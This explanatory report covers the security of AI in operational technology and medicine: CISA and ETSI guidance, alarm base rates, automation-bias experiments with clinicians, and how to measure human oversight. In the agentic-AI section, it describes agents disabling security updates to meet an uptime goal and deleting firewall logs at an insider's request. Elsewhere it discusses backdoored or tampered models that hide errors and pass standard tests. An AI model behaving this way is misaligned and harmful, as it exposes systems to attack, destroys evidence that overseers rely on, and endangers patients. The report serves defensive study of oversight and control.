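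Missed faults are harder to count than false alarms. If the generator develops a serious fault once in five years, the station could wait years to discover that the model no longer detects such faults. Models can become less accurate as equipment and operating conditions change, a problem known as drift. Testing the model on data from old faults every few months would reveal some of this decline sooner. The principles also recommend software that looks for unusual behaviour in AI systems. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, an executive at Darktrace's US government business praises that advice, but Darktrace contributed to the principles and sells such software.

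Going back to the old method is easy in this case because the model only gives advice. It is harder when AI runs the equipment and staff no longer practise running it themselves. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey on manual operation in general, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours. Conventional automation could take over instead, but only if the plant has kept it working.

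The last control is a person who decides whether the model's output will affect the equipment. For a model that only advises, CISA and its partners suggest using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For example, if the model predicts a bearing fault 30 days ahead, an engineer would have time to check the bearing with a handheld vibration meter before ordering a replacement.

When AI changes control settings itself, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The principles therefore advise plants to limit AI control without a human in the loop. Plants can also require a person to step in when a reading crosses a safety threshold or when data from another sensor conflicts with the model's output. The principles do not ban unsupervised control and leave operators to decide how much to allow.

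Each control covers some of the gaps in the others. Suppose the vendor unknowingly ships an update that makes the model ignore one kind of bearing wear. The station's tests catch the problem if its recordings include that kind of wear. If they don't, the model goes live and stays within the thresholds because its other predictions are accurate enough. A technician who still measures vibration on regular rounds might find the wear. If nobody does, the generator's ordinary vibration cut-out should stop the machine before it breaks apart, provided the cut-out does not depend on the model. The push-based design makes it harder for a malicious update to reach the cut-out and disable it.

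### One real alarm in a hundred

CISA and its partners also advise operators to compare a model's false alarm rate with the base rate, meaning how often real faults occur. Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault, and the model detects 99 per cent of faults but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal readings. About 99 per cent of its alarms would then be false.

| In 10,000 readings | Number | Share that raises an alarm | Expected alarms |
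|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Normal readings | 9,999 | 1% | 99.99 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 100.98 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real (0.99 / 100.98 = 0.98 per cent), even though a vendor could truthfully call this model 99 per cent accurate.

If the model takes a reading every minute, 10,000 readings take about a week. The operators get 14 or 15 alarms a day, and on average one a week is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the operators spend almost 17 hours a week checking them.

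When 99 per cent of a model's alarms are false, operators learn to ignore it. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a planning guide for electric utilities from Idaho National Laboratory, lists this risk and its opposite: operators may ignore accurate advice after earlier errors, or trust the AI without checking it, which is called automation bias. False alarms also distract operators from other work and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns.

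Even if the model caught every fault, the share of real alarms would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 normal readings would make about half the alarms real. Requiring a second detector to agree before raising an alarm could achieve the same result, if that detector were equally good and made its mistakes independently. The two would agree on a false alarm for only 0.01 per cent of normal readings, and would still agree on about 98 per cent of faults.

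Two detectors on the same generator rarely make fully independent mistakes. A sudden but harmless change in load could set off both, so the real improvement would be smaller. The station could also wait for several abnormal readings in a row, since a real fault usually lasts longer than a minute. This would delay the warning by a few minutes, which matters little if the model is meant to predict a failure 30 days away.

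The fictional generator plan requires false alarms to be rare but gives no number. A buyer would learn more by asking how many alarms the model would raise each week at its own plant, and how many would be real.

### Explainability tools and missing standards

An explanation of a model's output might help operators decide which alarms to investigate first. CISA and its partners encourage plants to ask for outputs that come with reasons, and to explore tools that try to show why a model reached a result. But they acknowledge that these tools were designed to help AI developers, and call it "an open question" whether the tools would be adequate for operational technology (OT).

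Operators have to verify even a good explanation. If the explanation for an alarm is high vibration, the operator still has to find out whether the generator is really vibrating. The principles recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. These checks are more useful against tampering than explanations are, because an attacker who has altered the model may have altered its explanations too.

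CISA and its partners say that international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI, but advise operators to judge how well current standards fit their plants. In a briefing, the International Society of Automation (ISA) proposes "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems.

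The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more specific advice. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced in April that NIST would develop a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. They want it to cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and older equipment. NIST is also revising its main OT security guide, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The changes it announced in September include more on water systems, rail and ships, but the list does not mention AI.

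### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Six agencies from five of the seven countries, all but Germany and the Netherlands, published separate guidance on AI agents. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026) followed the next day. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

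One example is an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible. It turns off security updates because they require restarts, which meets the goal but leaves the system open to attack. In another, an agent installs software patches and has permission to change files across the company's devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes records that might reveal an attack. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the insider worded the request.

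ASD's ACSC and its partners also want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this choice could exempt its own actions. Organisations should begin with limited access and expand it only as they learn how the agent behaves.

This guidance mainly concerns IT environments, and it refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT. Some of its advice needs adapting for a plant, such as the recommendation that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. In an office this usually only causes a delay, but a generator could overheat if an agent stopped adjusting its cooling while the temperature was rising. The agent's failsafe would have to hand control to a conventional controller. Physical damage is also harder to reverse than a software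 error such as a deleted file, which can be restored from a backup.

Lee reports that some companies are exploring agents for mines and for battery, solar and wind farms. An agent that drafts maintenance orders for a person to approve might count as low-risk, but it would be hard to say the same of one that controls a battery farm.

### Voluntary advice and small utilities

The December principles are voluntary. They have reached operators, but there is less evidence that operators follow them. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed them on to water utilities the day after their publication. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, written for the power plant operator NAES, Wills explains how to apply them. Before adopting AI to monitor a turbine, for example, a plant should record which systems it affects, what would happen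 if it failed, and whether it only advises or can influence the controls. Neither source reports that a plant has changed its practices.

Defenders of the principles reply that voluntary advice can gain force in other ways. Damon Small, a board member at the security company Xcape, told ClearanceJobs that utilities use such guidance in audits and vendor requirements, and that regulators often adopt similar language. Insurers and company boards may also ask whether an operator follows it. This is plausible, but Small gives no example involving these principles. In the same article, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs worries that plants change slowly while vendors and internal teams add AI quickly, and warns that organisations could treat the advice as a box-ticking exercise.

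Relying on contracts favours large buyers. A national power company can demand disclosure and an off switch, while a small town's water utility may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. A 2024 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that differences in resources strongly affect how infrastructure operators adopt AI and manage its risks. TechRepublic's *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* adds that a lack of security expertise in the OT sector could prevent the advice from working.

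Some utilities lack the basic protections that the principles build on. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or no password, or shared a network with other equipment. Pushing data out to an AI system offers little protection if an attacker can already reach the pumps from the internet.

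The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, responded to those attacks by calling for mandatory security rules, but only for federal agencies' equipment. The rules would not cover a town's water utility. In November the group published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. One, according to The IT Nerd, is better cybersecurity funding for operators with few resources.

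Jones and colleagues provide a free planning workbook for electric utilities of every size, including small municipal ones. The worksheets cover what happens when the AI fails, whether operators can take over smoothly, and who has authority to shut it down. The workbook puts predictive maintenance in the lowest of four investment categories, partly because utilities can use data they already collect. A small utility may therefore find the model easier to afford than the staff needed to check its alarms.

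Such a utility can also decide against AI. NSA (2025) summarised the December advice as adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, and CISA and its partners tell operators to consider established technology first. Jones and colleagues cite multi-sector industry data in which 95 per cent of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments. A utility with nobody to check the alarms may be safer keeping its existing maintenance schedule, but it still needs to ask its vendors whether the next update will add AI.

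## Clinicians given wrong advice by AI: how oversight is tested

A person who checks an AI system's output makes the result safer only if they catch enough of its mistakes without changing too many correct answers to wrong ones. Medical researchers test this by giving doctors AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and counting how often the doctors notice.

### Two experiments with mammograms

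*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

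| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to the share of AI errors that the radiologists caught. It may be slightly too low, because it leaves out cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category.

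The third column shows that even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a different rating almost one time in five. If these rates held across the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced readers would have given about 15 wrong ratings each and the very experienced 11 or 12, compared with 12 for the sham system alone. Some of these errors would matter little to a patient, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same follow-up.

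Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. A later study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham and described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, included that comparison and used a commercial tool's real mistakes. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

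False marks did less harm. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39 per cent with AI, compared with 21 per cent without. So the readers could dismiss wrong marks, but the absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at the missed cancers slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change was small compared with the fall in detection, so the readers may have seen much the same things and judged them differently. Everyone did the AI session second, so the order of the sessions could also have affected the results.

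This matters for the head-scan tool, because an attacker who wanted to hurt patients would probably make it leave bleeds unmarked.

Experience helps in some tasks more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only seven times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 with or without AI.

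### Physicians given faulty language-model advice

Clinicians can easily re-examine a spot marked on an image, but advice from a language model can be harder to check because it comes as a complete diagnosis with reasons.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

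Three assessors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians in the sound-advice group averaged 84.9 per cent and those in the faulty-advice group 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but the faulty-advice group received errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the difference in the cases with errors was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

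The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but some may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

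Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Automation bias in medicine may therefore be partly a general difficulty with advice from a source that is usually right.

### When an overseer makes things worse

Suppose the head-scan tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist catches 60 per cent of those errors, which corrects 30 and leaves 20. She also wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 38 new errors. The hospital ends up with 58 wrong results, eight more than if it had accepted every output.

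She breaks even when the errors she adds equal the errors she corrects. She corrects 30, so she can afford to spoil 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3.2 per cent. For any system, the break-even override rate is

h × e / (1 − e)

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong and h is the share of those errors that the overseer catches. Here that is 0.60 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.032. If the tool improved and made only 10 errors in 1,000, the same radiologist would correct six, and could afford to override only 0.6 per cent of its correct outputs. The better the system, the harder it is for a person to improve on it.

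This count gives every error the same weight, though errors are rarely equally bad. If the tool's 50 errors were all missed bleeds, and each wrong override led only to an unnecessary second scan, the radiologist would have found 30 bleeds and caused 38 extra scans, which most hospitals would accept. Researchers testing oversight therefore have to report what kinds of errors the overseer corrected and added, as well as the totals.

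*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing these results with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why an overseer might catch few errors. She may have low sensitivity, meaning that she is poor at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or a response bias towards accepting outputs, meaning that she needs a lot of evidence before she objects. This bias depends on her criterion, the level of suspicion at which she overrides the system.

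In the standard version of the theory, every output arouses some suspicion, and wrong outputs arouse more on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the share of errors caught (H) and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the radiologist, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.04) is −1.75, so her d′ is 2.0. Her criterion is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], or 0.75. A criterion of zero would be neutral, and a positive one means she leans towards accepting the output.

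The table keeps her sensitivity at 2.0 and changes only her criterion.

| How readily she overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left | Errors added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readily | 76% | 10% | 12 | 95 | 107 |
| As in the example | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Only when fairly sure | 37% | 1% | 31 | 10 | 41 |

The overseer becomes useful by catching fewer errors, so telling overseers to be more sceptical can backfire if the AI is usually right. At a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0, even the best possible criterion leaves about 40 wrong results. Further improvement has to come from greater sensitivity, for example through better information about the patient.

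Workplace rules can also affect how much doubt people need before they override an AI system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives the example of people who must file a report whenever they override the system. They may accept an output they doubt because they fear they could not justify changing it.

An overseer also has to act in time. If 10 of the radiologist's 30 corrections come after the patient has gone home, only 20 prevent harm. The mammography studies recorded reading time instead of time to intervene. In the Nottingham study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A test in a control room would have to measure the time from when the wrong output appears until the equipment is safe.

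### The MASAI screening trial

The strongest evidence for AI with human oversight comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

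Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The higher detection rate would be less reassuring if AI screening missed other cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

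That difference could be due to chance. The study was designed to show only that AI did not raise the rate by 20 per cent or more, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was clearer, with a rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

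It is less certain whether the extra cancers needed treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that finding them was a real benefit, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the cancers would never have caused harm.

The results of MASAI and the experiments with planted errors are compatible because the studies measured different things. MASAI tested a whole screening programme that used a good AI system, and wrong advice was presumably much rarer there than in the experiments. A radiologist who follows such a system too readily can still do better overall than one without it. But the published results do not include how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, so they are of little help in predicting what would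 happen if the system became much worse.

The MASAI results also apply only to version 1.7 of Transpara, the program used in the trial. When *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared this version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms, the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent. This was an improvement, but it shows that an update can change which women get a second reader. If somebody tampered with the model so that certain cancers scored 9, women with those cancers could lose both the mark on the image and the second radiologist.

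Other programmes avoid this weakness. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI, as a third reader, could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. A compromised model could still waste the radiologists' time with false alarms, but it could not remove a human reading. The drawback is that this design does not reduce the radiologists' workload.

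### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

A doctor who relies on AI for months may become worse at working without it. That would weaken the common failsafe of switching the system off and letting people take over.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled at colonoscopy without AI after they started using it. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

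Before the doctors had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had also risen, from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload might explain the result (comment for Science Media Centre UK, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists.

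In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients even with the AI switched on, no better than before they had it. Since such tools raised detection in earlier trials, something else, such as a different mix of patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare AI days with non-AI days exaggerate how much the AI helps. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

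*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian study, notes that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned whether AI tools for colonoscopy help as much as trials suggested. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies. AI may well affect people who are learning a skill differently from people who already have it, but no large trial has yet shown this.

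### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* proposes four conditions that help to explain what these experiments test and what they leave out.

| Condition | Definition | How a radiologist could fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | The report has already gone out, or the override button does not work |
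| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy | She sees the tool's score but not the patient's history |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is exhausted, or the work is so dull that her attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her department rewards speed, and she gives that priority |

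Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight requires all four. Each is a matter of degree, and how much an overseer needs depends on the task. An office worker who reviews applications may have enough causal power if she can disregard the system's recommendation, while a factory worker beside a robot needs a stop button.

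Hospitals can make someone responsible for overseeing an AI system without giving them any real means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of human control. *Don't blame me* (2026) examined how overseers feel in this position, using an experiment in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

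The medical experiments mostly test epistemic access, meaning whether clinicians can tell that the AI's advice is wrong. Participants could reject any suggestion without asking permission, and no manager was waiting for the result. Oversight might work less well in hospitals where overriding the AI causes delays or arguments than it did in these experiments.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check human oversight in a real workplace. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias. This is cheap, but a department could meet every item on the list and still miss most errors. An experiment in which staff oversee the system for a set time, while researchers count the errors they catch, gives much better evidence, but it needs specialists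 and the hospital may have to repeat it after an update or staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. Regulators are moving in this direction too. A draft European standard has a clause on automation bias, and the US Food and Drug Administration expects user testing for some devices.

### Remedies for automation bias

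When the 2023 mammography experiment appeared, Dratsch suggested safeguards in a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). These included showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have since tested some of these ideas and a few others.

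Explanations of AI advice have helped less than many people hoped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that most explanation tools produce an approximate account after the model has reached its result, and different tools can give contradictory accounts of the same result. A convincing explanation may then make a doctor more confident without making her better at spotting errors. In the 2023 experiment, the sham system could display a heatmap of each mammogram, and the radiologists still followed its wrong suggestions.

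Better evidence supports confidence displays. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the 2025 trial, the physicians had six cases and could consult ChatGPT, now version 5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it does not show which of them helped.

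Each rating was an average from three language models of different families, which could help against tampering. An attacker who alters one model can also make it express high confidence, but has less influence over an average that includes other models. The general accuracy figure offers no such protection, because backdoored models perform normally on standard tests and a high score would only encourage doctors to trust them.

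Another remedy is to have the doctor record her own opinion before she sees the AI's. Sterz and colleagues recommend this because an early suggestion makes people notice the evidence that fits it. Forming her own opinion first also keeps the doctor in practice at working unaided. But she has to read every case in full, which would lose much of the time saved in the MASAI trial, and she can still change her mind for the wrong reason after seeing the AI's opinion.

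The clinician's first opinion should also include the next step in the patient's care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists judged breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model, some of which were wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where a trainee categorised the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, the trainee still followed that estimate when choosing the next step in care.

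A hospital can also plant known wrong outputs in daily work and remove them before they affect anyone. This would keep staff alert and measure how many errors they catch. The trials described above planted errors to measure doctors' performance but did not test whether regular planting improves it. Regular planting might also lead doctors to override more correct outputs. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual, and a list with more AI errors than usual could have a similar effect. Small tests are also imprecise. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 per cent.

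Training is the most common proposal, but in the 2025 trial in Pakistan, twenty hours of instruction did not stop faulty advice from misleading the physicians. Sánchez adds that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. The content of the training may also matter. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who encountered the system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combines a lecture with practice on an AI chatbot.

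A simple warning is probably not enough to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even when researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

### From the laboratory to the clinic and the control room

Wrong advice is far more common in these experiments than it should be in a clinic, because researchers need many errors when they have few participants and little time. It made up 30 per cent of the test cases in the 2023 mammography experiment and half the cases in the two ChatGPT trials. The share was lower in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), at 12 of 90 chest X-rays, or 13 per cent.

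It is unclear whether these experiments overstate or understate how well doctors catch AI errors in daily work. Doctors who keep meeting errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they usually would. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely when a system is nearly always right, because it then makes sense to focus on other things. On the other hand, doctors may take more care with real patients, since a mistake in an experiment hurts nobody.

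Evidence from real clinics is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The notes of doctors who had its reports were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it does not show whether the specialists would have caught mistakes.

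Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians using the model did not recognise how poor it was because each of them saw one patient at a time. Nobody had tampered with the model, but clinicians could fail to notice a tampered one for the same reason.

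The numbers do not apply directly to other sectors, or even to all of medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has tested people who perform ultrasound scans. A radiologist can recheck the original image, but an operator at the water utility may have only the AI's summary of the alarms and a few minutes to act on it. Other sectors can still use the method. The utility, for example, could replay old alarms in a simulator, leave a chlorine warning out of some summaries, and record how many operators notice the omission and how long they take.

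None of the experiments described here used a model that an attacker had tampered with. The researchers either wrote the wrong advice or used a commercial product's ordinary mistakes. An attacker could choose the kind of error that doctors miss most often, such as a missing mark, and could let the model work correctly for months before using the backdoor. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began.

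Weak oversight might still expose an attack that harmed many patients. If doctors catch one wrong output in five and each catch is independent, they have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. The chance would be lower if the attacker kept repeating an error that doctors find hard to see. A single wrong output also looks like an ordinary AI mistake, so to expose the attack, the doctor has to report it and somebody has to compare it with reports from other doctors and hospitals.

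## From a British code of practice to a European security standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, and it became a European Standard a little over ten months later. The code's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle consists of short provisions, nearly all of which contain either "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, but companies that claim to follow it must meet the requirements that apply to them.

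### Three versions of the text

Between May and August 2024, DSIT asked for views on a plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of the 116 people and organisations who answered that question agreed. Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, and others wanted compulsory requirements at once. The government pointed to the broad support and kept the code voluntary. It also added a principle on disposing of data and models and commissioned the software company Kainos to write a guide to implementing the code.

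DSIT then took the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 72 separate items to track (ETSI, 2025). In December the specification became a European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

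| | Code of Practice | TS 104 223 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 31 January 2025 | Published April 2025 | Adopted 8 December 2025 |
| Who took part | DSIT, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and 123 respondents | ETSI's committee on securing AI | The same committee, and standards bodies from over 30 European countries |
| Main change | | Relates its roles to those in the EU's AI Act | Makes all outside references optional |
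| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary for companies, but national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it |

ETSI's April specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including a 2023 beta version of OpenAI's safety framework. The European Standard lists the same documents as optional reading. The change matters because a company could hardly have shown that it conformed to all 21.

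In the original consultation, 72 respondents gave a location, and only about five of them (7 per cent) were organisations from the rest of Europe, although some trade bodies also had members in other countries. European standards bodies took part later, in a three-month approval procedure that ended on 8 December. After it, the provisions on supply chains and human responsibility still had exactly the same wording as in the British code.

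### Securing the supply chain

In the standard's terms, the vendor of the head-scan tool is a developer, the hospital is a system operator, and the radiologists are end-users. A vendor that also installs or runs the tool for the hospital counts as a system operator too.

All six provisions of Principle 7, on the supply chain, use "shall". ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as TR 104 128, gives examples of how to meet each one. Its introduction suggests using the examples to plan tests, though the guide does not cover how to verify conformity. The checks in the table adapt the examples to the head-scan tool.

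| Requirement | Who must meet it | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow secure software supply-chain processes | Developers and operators | Pick several components, trace each to an approved source and recalculate its hash |
| Be able to justify in writing any component that is poorly documented or poorly secured | Operators | Pick a component with no documentation and ask for the reasons and the alternatives considered |
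| Assess the risks of such components and reduce them | Developers and operators | Read the risk assessment and confirm that the promised scans and monitoring took place |
| Share the justification with users in an accessible form | Operators | Ask a radiologist to find it |
| Evaluate released models again before using them | Developers and operators | Ask for results from the exact version in use and repeat some of the tests |
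| Tell users before updating a model | Operators | Compare the dates of the notices with the dates of the updates |

The standard allows risky components as long as the company can explain its choice. In one of the guide's examples, a company wants to use a fraud-detection model from a public website because it raises fewer false alarms than any other. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't supply any. The company records how the model compares with the alternatives, scans it for hidden code and tests whether misleading inputs can fool it. It then starts by trying the model on low-risk cases, tells the customers involved, and hires former members of the development team to help with testing.

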